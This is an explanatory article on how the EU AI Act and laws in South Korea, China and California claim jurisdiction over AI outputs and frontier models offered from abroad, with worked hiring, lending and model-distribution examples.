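# Jurisdiction over AI outputs and where frontier models are offered

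## What does it mean to claim jurisdiction over an AI system's outputs?

Output-based jurisdiction is a state's claim to regulate an AI system because the system's output has users or effects in its territory, even if the developer has no office there and the computers that run the system are on another continent. An output is anything the system produces from a user's input, such as text, an image, a prediction or a score. The most prominent claim is in the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. Parts of the law already apply, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

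Claims of jurisdiction over AI outputs matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these models, and people almost everywhere use them, so most governments that want to regulate them have to regulate foreign companies. A developer that dislikes a country's rules can keep a product out of the country, build a separate version for it, or, in principle, move its own operations. Meta and Apple have both held back AI products from users in the EU, though they mostly blamed data protection and competition law rather than AI law.

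### Making rules and enforcing them

"Jurisdiction" covers different powers, and a state often has one without another. A state uses rule-making jurisdiction when it declares that its law applies to some conduct. It uses enforcement jurisdiction when it compels obedience, for instance by searching an office or collecting a fine.

The standard reference is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks, and Turkey had prosecuted the French officer on watch. France protested that Turkey had no authority over a Frenchman's conduct outside Turkish territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey. It held that a state may apply its laws, in its own courts, to acts abroad unless international law forbids it. The court was much stricter about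 enforcement, and held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The rule on enforcement still holds, but the first rule has weakened because states have come to expect a real connection between the regulating state and the conduct.

An AI law can therefore claim much wider jurisdiction than its authorities can enforce, and legislatures try to narrow the gap by giving those authorities someone within reach. The EU AI Act covers the authorised representatives of foreign providers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, provides for a comparable representative in Article 27. The EDPB, the board of European data-protection regulators, sets out this representative's duties in its guidelines.

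South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the Framework Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026 and works in a similar way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that Article 36 obliges larger foreign AI businesses to appoint a representative with a Korean address. The US International Trade Administration gives the thresholds: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or a million average daily users in Korea. Meeting any one may be enough. A company that fails to appoint a representative risks a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $21,000. That is hardly a threat to a company of this size, so any pressure the Act puts on large foreign developers probably comes from the science ministry's power to order a halt to non-compliant practices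 and from the developers' wish to keep their Korean business.

China's method doesn't require the foreign company's cooperation. Under Article 20 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation held by AGORA, the internet regulator notifies other agencies of non-compliant services from outside the mainland, and those agencies take "technical measures and other necessary measures". The obvious technical measure is to block the service, which a state can do entirely within its own territory.

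Private lawsuits also raise the questions of which country's courts may hear a case and which country's law they should apply. *A Study on International Jurisdiction and Governing Law Regarding Generative AI Models* (Jeon, 2024) examines both questions for copyright and privacy disputes. The AI laws discussed here, by contrast, rely mainly on public authorities.

### What can connect a state to an AI service

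A state that makes rules for conduct abroad needs some link to that conduct, and an AI service offers five plausible ones.

The most traditional basis for jurisdiction is the company's place of establishment, where it has its registered seat or at least a real office. Regulators can prove this link easily, and a company with an office in a country usually has staff and bank accounts there. For most governments, the drawback is that the frontier developers have their seats in other countries.

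A state can instead base jurisdiction on where the company offers its product. This depends on the company's choices, such as which countries its sign-up page accepts and which currencies it bills in. The company can remove this basis for jurisdiction by not selling in that state.

Server location can link an output to a country, but it is a poor guide to who benefits from the service or who is harmed by it. Depending on spare capacity, a company can send requests from a user in Paris to a data centre in Ohio one minute and one in Ireland the next, without the user noticing. Server location matters mainly for laws that require certain data to stay inside a country.

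Jurisdiction based on where the output is used differs from jurisdiction based on the place of sale, because the person who uses the output may never have dealt with the developer. For example, a consultancy in London can run a model, put the result in a report and email it to a client in Madrid. Basing jurisdiction on use appeals to regulators who worry that firms will run a system offshore and import the results. The main objection is that a company can come under a foreign law because of what someone else did.

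Harm is the widest link because it can affect someone who neither bought the service nor saw the output, such as a pensioner deceived by a fraudster using a cloned voice. Use and harm often occur in the same country, but not when a bank relies on an AI system's score to refuse a loan to someone abroad.

### Four ways a model reaches its users

How much a developer can do about any of these links depends on how it distributes the model.

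A developer that offers a model through its own app or website, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, runs the service and decides who may open an account. It can see the user's internet address and often a phone number or payment card, so it can block or change the service according to where the user appears to be, a practice called geofencing. On phones it shares this control with Apple and Google, whose app stores list apps country by country.

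An API lets other software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's or a cloud company's servers. The developer chooses its business customers and can cut them off, but it mostly sees requests coming from the customers' own computers. If an Australian travel agency builds a chatbot on the API, the developer knows about the agency but may know little about the tourists who use the chatbot. To keep outputs out of a particular country, the developer has to rely largely on contract terms and the customer's honesty.

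When a developer offers a model through another company's cloud, that company also controls access to it. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service. The cloud company signs up and bills customers, and it makes a model available in only some of its data-centre regions. The developer influences access through its agreement with the cloud company, but has less direct contact with customers than it would through its own API.

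A developer gives up most of its control over a model when it releases the weights for download. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and decide who else gets to use it. The developer can attach a licence that excludes certain countries, and the website that hosts the files can refuse some downloads, but neither can switch off a copy on somebody else's machine.

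Some laws explicitly cover several of these channels. China's measures count a company as a service provider when it works "through programmable interfaces". Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use it, copy it, modify it or build it into other software, a definition broad enough to cover all four channels.

### One hiring decision

Suppose a company in California sells a recruitment tool built on its own frontier model, which runs in a data centre in Singapore. An employer in Toronto with no office in Europe buys the tool and uses it to rank job applicants who live in Berlin.

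| Link | Where it points |
|---|---|
| Establishment | The United States for the developer, Canada for the employer |
| Offer of the product | Canada |
| Servers | Singapore |
| Use of the output | Canada, where recruiters read the ranking; arguably Germany, whose residents it sorts |
| Harm | Germany, where a wrongly rejected applicant lives |

These links can coexist, and international law does not assign the case to a single state. All four countries could claim some authority over the same ranking, with the EU legislating for Germany. Small changes in the facts can change the links. If the employer opens a Berlin office to do the hiring, it gains an establishment in Germany. If the developer shifts its computing from Singapore to Japan, that changes one row of the table but does not affect the applicants' position.

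### The links that five laws use

Of the five laws compared here, only the EU AI Act lists the use of an output as a ground for applying to a foreign company. South Korea's Act has a similar ground, based on effects. The GDPR and the Chinese measures apply mainly according to how a company deals with people in the territory, and the Californian law applies according to the developer's computing power and revenue.

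The EU Act applies on several grounds, according to the current text of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers anywhere that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market, which means making them available there for the first time in the course of business, paid or free. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. Neither provision covers the hiring tool, which an American company sold to a Canadian one. Article 2(1)(c), the output rule, might cover it, because it applies to foreign providers and deployers "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Act does not define that phrase, but if a ranking read in Toronto counts as used in the Union because it concerns people in Berlin, both companies have duties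 under the Act. The applicants come within the Act under Article 2(1)(g), as affected persons located in the Union, but that provision by itself puts no duty on a foreign company.

The output rule also covers only AI *systems*. General-purpose models are covered through the market test. In the example, the developer sells a finished tool and so is the provider of a system. If the employer had built the tool itself on the developer's API, the employer would probably be both its provider and its deployer, and the output rule would not obviously extend to the company that made the model. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for those uses until 2 December 2027.

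On the same facts, the Canadian employer may well fall outside the GDPR while falling inside the AI Act. Under *Article 3 Territorial scope*, the GDPR applies to data processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union, wherever the processing happens, so a Berlin office that did the hiring could not avoid the GDPR by using servers in Singapore. If a company has no establishment in the Union, the people concerned must be there, and the processing must relate either to offering them goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour. Thomas Helbing's *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)* explains that what counts is actual presence, not nationality or permanent residence, so a Canadian spending a month in Berlin qualifies but a German on holiday in Toronto does not. The Berlin applicants meet the presence requirement, but inviting job applications is not plainly a service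 to them, and ranking a CV once is not plainly monitoring. Hickman and Harper's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, written shortly before the Act's publication, draws the same contrast in general terms: the GDPR requires activity at least partly aimed at the EU, while the AI Act's output rule, read literally, does not.

Article 4(1) of South Korea's AI Framework Act covers acts abroad that affect the domestic market or users in Korea. The Berlin ranking affects neither, but if the applicants were in Seoul, the Act would probably apply. The duties would also be heavier than usual, because CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes employment assessments under "high-impact AI". An applicant who never operates the tool may not be a "user" of it, so the stronger argument for applying the Act would be the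 effect on the Korean labour market. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this test could be broader than the EU's because an indirect effect might suffice without any sale in Korea, but the EU's output rule does not require a sale either. If the Korean test is broader, it is because an effect on a market can occur even when nobody in the country uses the output.

China's measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other central regulators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They regulate outputs in detail, banning certain political content and requiring labels on generated images, but they apply to a company because it provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes enterprises that use the technology without offering it to that public. If the Toronto employer used the tool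 internally to rank applicants in Shanghai, it would apparently stay outside the measures, even though the ranking would determine who got a job there.

SB 53 has no express territorial test. The enacted text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry chose the same computing figure for its "high-performance AI" category, but the Korean law requires an effect on Korean users or markets. General limits on state power under Californian and US constitutional law determine how far SB 53 binds a developer in Paris or Beijing. Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil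 penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

The Californian developer in the example would owe the same duties under SB 53 whether the applicants lived in Berlin or Fresno. Those duties concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than unfair hiring. Some apply before any customer has received an output. For example, a large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

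## When is an output "used in" the European Union?

The AI Act does not define "used in the Union", so lawyers disagree about cases like an AI system's ranking of Berlin applicants that recruiters read in Toronto. Some hold that an output is used where somebody acts on it, others that it is used where the person it affects lives. In cross-border hiring or lending, those places are often on different continents.

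### The wording of Article 2(1)(c)

The output rule applies to providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Most of its terms cause some difficulty.

The first difficulty with the output rule is the definition of "provider" in Article 3, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form. A company becomes a provider only if it places its system on the market or puts it into service. Only the Union market counts, so a company that has never sold in Europe cannot become a provider by placing a system on the market, even though the output rule exists for systems that nobody sells in Europe. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use "or for own use in the Union". If "in the Union" qualifies only "own use", the Californian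 developer became a provider when it supplied its tool to the Toronto employer. If it qualifies both kinds of use, the output rule hardly ever applies to a foreign provider that Article 2(1)(a) does not already cover. A court would be reluctant to leave half of the rule without effect, so the second reading probably won't protect many companies.

"Output" is a broad term. Under Article 3 an AI system generates "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", so a credit score, a logo and a thermostat setting all qualify. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a taxonomy of ways to get around AI rules, argues that if a human decides something between the AI system and the European end of the process, it becomes doubtful whether Europeans are using an AI output at all. Suppose a Toronto recruiter reads an AI system's ranking of candidates, draws up her own shortlist and emails it to a manager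 in Berlin. On this argument, the manager is using the recruiter's list and not the AI system's output. The argument has some force if she really reconsidered the candidates and very little if she copied out the top five names. But the ranking is a recommendation, and so an output, and the recruiter used it when she relied on it. Her involvement therefore gives the employer a better argument that the use took place in Toronto, not that there was no AI output.

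The output rule covers an "AI system", which excludes general-purpose models, but a frontier developer's own chatbot is an AI system built on such a model. Even if an American developer doesn't offer its chatbot in Europe, the rule can still apply to answers that a customer outside Europe uses in Europe.

The rule could apply to a system that a developer never releases. Frontier companies often use their models internally first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats the output rule as one of several arguments for applying the Act to such use. If a developer in San Francisco runs an unreleased system and sends the results to its staff in Paris, the output is used in the Union. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, because the Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific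 research, and testing before a system reaches the market.

Article 2 exempts systems that nobody has placed on the Union market if their output is used in the Union exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is a small clue that the legislature saw the output rule as more than a supplement to the rules on sales, since otherwise it would not have needed the exemption. The exemption does not show where an output is used, however. In ordinary English, a recruiter uses a ranking and an applicant is subject to it, which favours Toronto as the place of use. If the legislature had wanted to cover every output that *affects* people in the Union, it could have written that.

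### The outsourcing worry in recital 22

EU laws open with numbered recitals that give the reasons for the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but not to contradict clear ones. *Recital 22*, on the European Commission's website, explains the reason for the output rule with the example of a company in the Union that hires a contractor abroad for a job involving a high-risk AI system. The contractor receives data from the Union, runs the system in its own country and sends back the result. The European company benefits from the system even though nobody has sold, installed or operated it in the Union.

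*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) uses recruitment as its example. A firm in Munich could avoid the Act by paying a contractor in Bangalore to screen applicants, so that it buys a ranked list instead of ranking software. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) looks at the same problem from the contractor's side, using the example of a credit score that a company in Lagos produces and a European lender relies on. It contrasts this with a fraud-detection tool that an African bank uses only internally, which has a much weaker connection to the Act, if any.

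The recital gives two purposes: to prevent circumvention and to protect people in the Union. Both apply to the Munich firm's applicants, but the second can apply without the first. Circumvention occurs only if a European customer would otherwise have had to obtain a compliant system, while the protective purpose applies whenever the output could hurt someone in the Union, even if no European company is involved.

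A bigger problem is that the recital concerns output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that the output "is used" there. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) gives the example of a foreign company that supplies an AI-made logo under a contract forbidding the customer to use it in the EU. If the customer uses it there anyway, the article, read literally, applies to the supplier, even though the supplier did everything it reasonably could to stay out. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* adds that the rule is difficult in practice because a developer has to anticipate, while still building a system, whether anyone will later use its results in the EU.

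The European Parliament originally put an intention requirement into an article, but the final negotiations with the Council moved it to the recital. The legislature may have dropped the requirement deliberately, or it may have still wanted it and thought a recital was enough. Because "is used" doesn't refer to anyone's state of mind, a court could read the requirement back in without contradicting the text.

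The court would also have to decide whose intention counts. Benedikt Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, argues that it must be the deployer's or the private user's, because providers generally don't care what happens to an output. He thinks mere knowledge should be enough. On that view, the requirement would not protect the logo supplier, because the disobedient customer knows where it is using the logo.

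### Bartylla's test for offshoring

Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at the University of Marburg, has made one of the more careful attempts to give the rule a definite meaning. In a post that condenses a chapter in the German conference volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he distinguishes two situations that the rule treats alike.

In what he calls AI-outsourcing, somebody in the EU receives the output, as in the recital. For these cases, he proposes asking whether the foreign contractor would have placed the system on the EU market if it had supplied the system itself to that recipient. The Lagos company would have, because supplying scoring software to a European lender is an ordinary sale into the Union. The lender's purchase of scores therefore counts as use in the Union. The African bank's internal fraud tool fails the test because it has no European recipient.

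In AI-offshoring, the person who wants the output uses the system abroad, but the consequences reach the EU. Bartylla gives the example of a foreign headquarters that evaluates applications for a job in the EU. The hypothetical question doesn't help here because the recipient is also abroad, so Bartylla instead applies a three-part test, taking the parts in order.

**Physical surroundings.** When an AI system controls a physical place, its output is used there. An operator in Bangalore that uses AI to run the pumps of a water utility in Rotterdam is therefore producing outputs for use in the Union. A data centre in Virginia that controls its cooling with AI is not, even if a Dutch hospital depends on its servers. Bartylla accepts that such a system can endanger people in the EU but thinks the wording still excludes it. This part of the test is the easiest to apply, since an operator normally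 knows where its equipment is.

Many activities that the AI Act regulates already come under another EU law that deals with essentially similar risks, such as data-protection, banking or anti-discrimination law. For these activities, Bartylla would treat an output as used in the EU only if that other law covers the activity. The test works for his example of a foreign dating app that sorts its EU users with a biometric system the Act prohibits. The GDPR should normally cover the app because it offers those users a service, so the AI Act would cover it too.

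A loan application can have the opposite result. Suppose a resident of Madrid writes unprompted to a bank in Singapore, and the bank uses an AI system to score her application. EU banking rules exempt business that only the customer initiates, known as reverse solicitation. The bank also does not appear to be offering its services to people in the Union, as it would have to for the GDPR to apply. The score would fall outside the AI Act, although it decides whether somebody in Madrid gets a loan.

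The Toronto ranking is a harder case. The GDPR may well not cover the employer, for the reasons in the previous section. EU anti-discrimination law could cover the decision if the job is in Berlin, but probably doesn't if the successful applicant has to move to Toronto. Both laws deal with risks like those of an AI hiring tool, and Bartylla's post has no rule for choosing between them when only one of them applies. His test therefore makes the output rule more predictable for lending and online services than for recruitment.

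**The person affected.** Bartylla looks for the person affected only if neither of the first two parts applies. This part covers the remaining systems, which are those with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots and image generators, and those that help to decide arbitrations. If arbitrators in Singapore use an AI system to resolve a dispute between a Brazilian company and a freelancer in Milan, the output is used in Italy, at least for the freelancer. Bartylla acknowledges that this part of his test makes EU law apply very broadly.

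### The broader reading

The alternative is to treat an output as used in the Union whenever it puts somebody there at risk. The Singapore bank and the Toronto employer would then come under the Act, and probably the Virginia data centre too. The Act would also cover an American company that monitors its staff in Lisbon from an office in Chicago, as many people would expect of an EU law on high-risk AI. This reading fits the recital's aim of protecting people in the Union, and Article 1's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union.

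Bartylla has three objections. The first is that other EU laws strike a deliberate balance between protecting Europeans and letting them deal with foreign businesses, and he sees no sign that the AI Act was meant to upset it. In his view, a bank that may lawfully answer an applicant's letter from Madrid without following EU banking rules should not come under EU law just because it scored the applicant with software. This objection is strongest where another law contains an express exception, as banking law does. It is weaker for the GDPR, because Parliament and the Council knew the GDPR's formula about offering services and monitoring behaviour and wrote something different in the AI Act, which suggests they wanted a different result.

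His second objection concerns Article 2(1)(g), under which the Act applies to affected persons in the Union. Parliament introduced that provision for cases where somebody had placed the system on the EU market or put it into service there, so it did not extend the Act to any new foreign company. Bartylla argues that an affected-person test under the output rule would cover foreign companies that Parliament had left out. But the final text of Article 2(1)(g) no longer contains Parliament's limit. He finds no evidence that the policy changed with the wording, but this is an argument from silence, and supporters of the broader reading can answer that the new wording is itself evidence of a change in policy.

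The third objection is that companies need to know in advance whether the Act applies. The broader reading is easier for an employer to apply, since it only has to look at applicants' addresses, but much harder for a provider, which may know nothing about the people its customers use the system on.

Bartylla's narrower reading fits the word "used" better, but the broader reading better fits the recital's protective purpose. The Court of Justice, the final authority on EU law, gives considerable weight to purpose when it interprets protective legislation, so a company that relies on the narrower reading is taking a real risk.

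Bartylla would limit the rule further for providers. The person who uses an output in the EU triggers the rule, but most of the duties fall on the provider. Bartylla considers this disproportionate, and so contrary to Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, if the provider has taken all reasonable steps to prevent use in the EU, such as putting warnings in the system. The supplier of the logo would then escape the rule if its contractual ban and any other precautions were enough. Article 2 contains no such defence, so a court would have to derive it from the Charter. The court would also have to decide whether a warning that everybody ignores is a reasonable precaution or whether the provider must block European users by technical means.

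### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

The legislature could have settled these questions in 2026, when it amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, but it kept the 2024 wording of Article 2(1)(c). The signed text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes three other changes to Article 2. It replaces paragraph 2, on products covered by other EU safety laws, and paragraph 7, on data protection, and adds paragraph 13, which lets the Commission limit some duties where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

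The amendment did change a company's obligations once the rule applies to it. A guide with the same name, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026 and reports that it delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The amendment also added two prohibited practices, which concern AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material.

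The output rule determines which companies the Act applies to, but each duty and prohibition has its own conditions. The ban on intimate images is an example. Suppose a blackmail business outside the EU uses a "nudification" app to make pictures of a woman in Spain and sends them to her. The app's developer has never offered it in Europe. The output has plainly been used in the Union. The blackmailers are deployers, and the amended Article 5 prohibits their use of the app. But it prohibits the developer only from placing such a system on the market or putting it into service. The developer has not placed the app on the Union market, and whether it has put the app into service depends on the same ambiguous definition as before.

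### The Commission's guidelines on transparency

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official explanation of the rule so far, though their main subject is Article 50 of the Act. That article requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, among other things. A few paragraphs of the guidelines explain whom these duties bind outside the EU.

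The Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines on 20 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations. The Commission has since adopted the guidelines, according to its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which carries the translations and was last updated on 5 November 2026.

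Paragraph 10 of the text approved in July covers foreign providers whose interactive or generative systems are not on the EU market. The output rule applies to them, but "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" their duties. The logo supplier would probably be safe because its customer's use was unauthorised. A supplier that has no such clause in its contract and sells to an advertising agency with known clients in Paris would have trouble arguing that the use was unforeseeable.

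The article itself makes no exception for incidental use, and the Commission cites recital 22 alongside it. In effect, the Commission has brought back something like the recital's intention requirement and applied it to providers, which Bartylla would not do. His own exception depends on how hard the provider tried to prevent use in the EU, while the Commission's depends mainly on the kind of use that occurred. A small developer in Peru that took no precautions, and whose generated image turned up unexpectedly in a Polish newspaper, would be more likely to qualify for the Commission's exception than for Bartylla's.

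The word "alone" in paragraph 10 implies that incidental use together with something else could be enough, but the Commission doesn't say what else. The paragraph also preserves the power of national market surveillance authorities to treat the outputs themselves as non-compliant, so an authority might object to a provider's unmarked images even if the provider has no duties of its own.

The Commission is stricter with deployers. Under paragraph 13, the duties bind a foreign deployer that foresees that its outputs will be disseminated and used in the Union. This includes directing or authorising distribution there, and "posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet". The Commission's example is a company outside the Union that makes a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the Union. The duties do not bind a deployer whose content reaches Europeans through channels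 that it could not foresee and does not control.

That example is easy because the company aimed at Europe. A harder case is a Mexican political party that makes a deepfake of an opponent for a Mexican election. If the party posts the clip on its public website, paragraph 13 appears to make it a deployer with a duty to label the clip under EU law, even if it wants no European viewers. If it shows the clip only at a closed meeting in Guadalajara, and a guest secretly records and uploads it, the party has no such duty. Almost everything on the open web is foreseeably visible in Europe, so for deepfakes the Commission's test covers most of the world's professional publishers. It is much broader than the GDPR's test for foreign businesses.

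The Commission narrows the group in other ways. People who post deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional reasons have no labelling duty, though the provider of the system must still mark the output. A platform that only hosts a deepfake is not a deployer, and neither is a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI.

These duties have applied since Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of older generative systems until 2 December to mark their outputs, and that deadline has passed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority.

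The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission describes them as a first interpretation, which it will review in light of enforcement and the Court's rulings. They also cover only Article 50. A court might extend the idea of foreseeable use to high-risk systems, since both kinds of case depend on the same words in Article 2. But a wrongful rejection for a job or a loan usually does more damage than a stray image in a newspaper, so a court may be less willing to excuse a provider for failing to foresee such a rejection.

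For the Toronto ranking, the question will start to matter in practice in December 2027, when the postponed duties for recruitment systems begin. Okoro and Radeljić want the Commission's AI Office to publish guidance specifically for companies outside the EU before such problems accumulate. They also point out that European customers may not wait for this guidance. A European lender needs information from its suppliers to meet its own duties, so it may write testing, documentation and audit requirements into its contract with the scoring company in Lagos. The company would then have to meet those requirements whether or not the output rule applies.

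## When does an API, a cloud service or a download put a model on the European market?

Because the output rule covers only AI systems, general-purpose models come under the AI Act through the market test in Article 2(1)(a). This test depends on whether a company has supplied the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, not on where somebody reads or acts on an answer.

The main guide to that question is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, C(2025) 5045). The Commission approved the text on 18 July 2025, two weeks before model providers' duties began. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and enforcement has started. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the part of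 the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

### What a model provider has to do

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training took ten times that much computation. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, so every frontier chatbot model is far above it.

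The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market there.

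The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

### The channels in paragraph 53

Paragraph 53 of the guidelines gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. In four of them (an API, a cloud computing service, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app), the developer can keep the model on servers that it or a cloud company controls. A developer in Seattle that opens its API to customers in Prague has placed the model on the Union market even if every server is in Oregon.

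In four other examples, the developer supplies a copy of the model by including it in a software library, uploading it to a public repository, delivering it on a physical medium or installing it on a customer's own infrastructure. Installation counts even for a single customer, so a developer that puts its model on a Frankfurt bank's private servers has the same duties as one that sells to the public.

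Companies that distribute another developer's model do not usually become its provider. If a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider. The Commission gives no similar example for cloud resale, but Amazon probably doesn't become the provider of Claude by offering it through Bedrock, since Anthropic developed the model and markets it under its own name.

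Public repositories raise a harder question, because most of them let people download files from almost anywhere. The Commission wants its examples read together with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, an online offer has to target customers in the Union, not just be accessible to them. Regulators usually look for signs such as delivery areas, languages and currencies, but a free download may have none of these. A developer in Hanoi that uploads a model without mentioning Europe could therefore argue that it has not entered the Union market. The argument is risky, because Europeans can obtain the model as easily as anyone else and the developer has done nothing to prevent it.

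A model is placed on the market only once. If a developer opens its API to Europeans in March and publishes the weights in June, it placed the model on the market in March. That date matters because providers of models that were on the Union market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of later models get no such period. The training summary is due by the day the model is placed on the market, according to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025).

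In the ninth example, a developer that only runs a model in-house still places it on the market if this use is "essential" for serving outside customers or affects the rights of people in the Union. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that the Act exempts models they never release. A developer that uses an unreleased model to decide which European users to ban from its platform would fit the example well.

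The meaning of "essential" is less clear. Suppose a developer never sells its largest model but uses it to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, and sells the smaller one in Europe. The large model was arguably essential for providing the smaller one. Whether it counts as essential could matter a good deal, because the Commission doesn't include the compute used to train the large model when it decides whether the small one passes 10^25 FLOP. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) criticises this method of counting because it could leave a very capable distilled model outside the systemic-risk rules.

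The internal-use example also has a weak basis in the Act's articles, which define placing on the market as a first *supply* for distribution or use. A company that runs its own model doesn't supply it to anyone in the ordinary sense. The Commission relies on recital 97, which exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential for serving third parties and does not affect people's rights. A court could find "supply" unclear and accept the Commission's reading, or it could decide that a recital cannot turn internal use into supply.

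### When the first customer is outside the EU

Many models reach Europe inside another company's product. Paragraphs 57 to 59 of the guidelines determine who is then responsible for the model.

Under paragraph 57, a developer that first supplies its model to a company on the Union market is the model's provider. If that company builds the model into a system and sells it, the company may be the provider of the *system*, with separate duties.

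Paragraph 58 covers a developer that first supplies its model outside the Union. If the customer builds the model into a system and places that system on the Union market or puts it into service in the Union, the model counts as placed on the market at the same moment. The Commission reasons that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply with the Act.

If a developer released a model in the United States early in 2025, but the model first reached Europe inside a product sold in 2026, it was placed on the Union market in 2026. So the developer apparently can't use the longer deadline for older models.

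Under paragraph 59, the original developer is the provider in these cases unless it has excluded the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the Union. If the developer has done this, the company that built the system and brought it to Europe becomes the provider of the model.

Suppose a developer in Vancouver trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and has no European customers. It first supplies the model to a software company in São Paulo, which builds a contract-drafting assistant and sells it to a law firm in Lisbon. The tasks are then divided as follows.

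| Task | Developer's terms do not mention Europe | Developer clearly excluded the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Write the model's technical documentation | Vancouver developer | São Paulo company |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary | Vancouver developer | São Paulo company |
| Notify the Commission and assess systemic risk | Vancouver developer | São Paulo company |
| Appoint an EU representative for the model | Vancouver developer | São Paulo company |
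| Meet the duties for the assistant as an AI system | São Paulo company | São Paulo company |
| Meet any duties for using the assistant | Lisbon law firm | Lisbon law firm |

Without an exclusion, the developer becomes a provider because of a sale it did not make and may not know about. It must also give the São Paulo company the documentation that system builders need. The developer can meet these obligations because it trained the model and has the records, but it may not learn of them until after the Lisbon sale.

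An exclusion leaves the work to a company that probably can't do it. The São Paulo company has never seen the training data. Clifford Chance explain that the Commission's template for the training summary requires the provider to name the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, measured by amount of content. If the company uses the model through an API, it doesn't control the security of the servers either. Slaughter and May make a similar criticism of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, under which a user can inherit a provider's duties without the knowledge or access to perform them.

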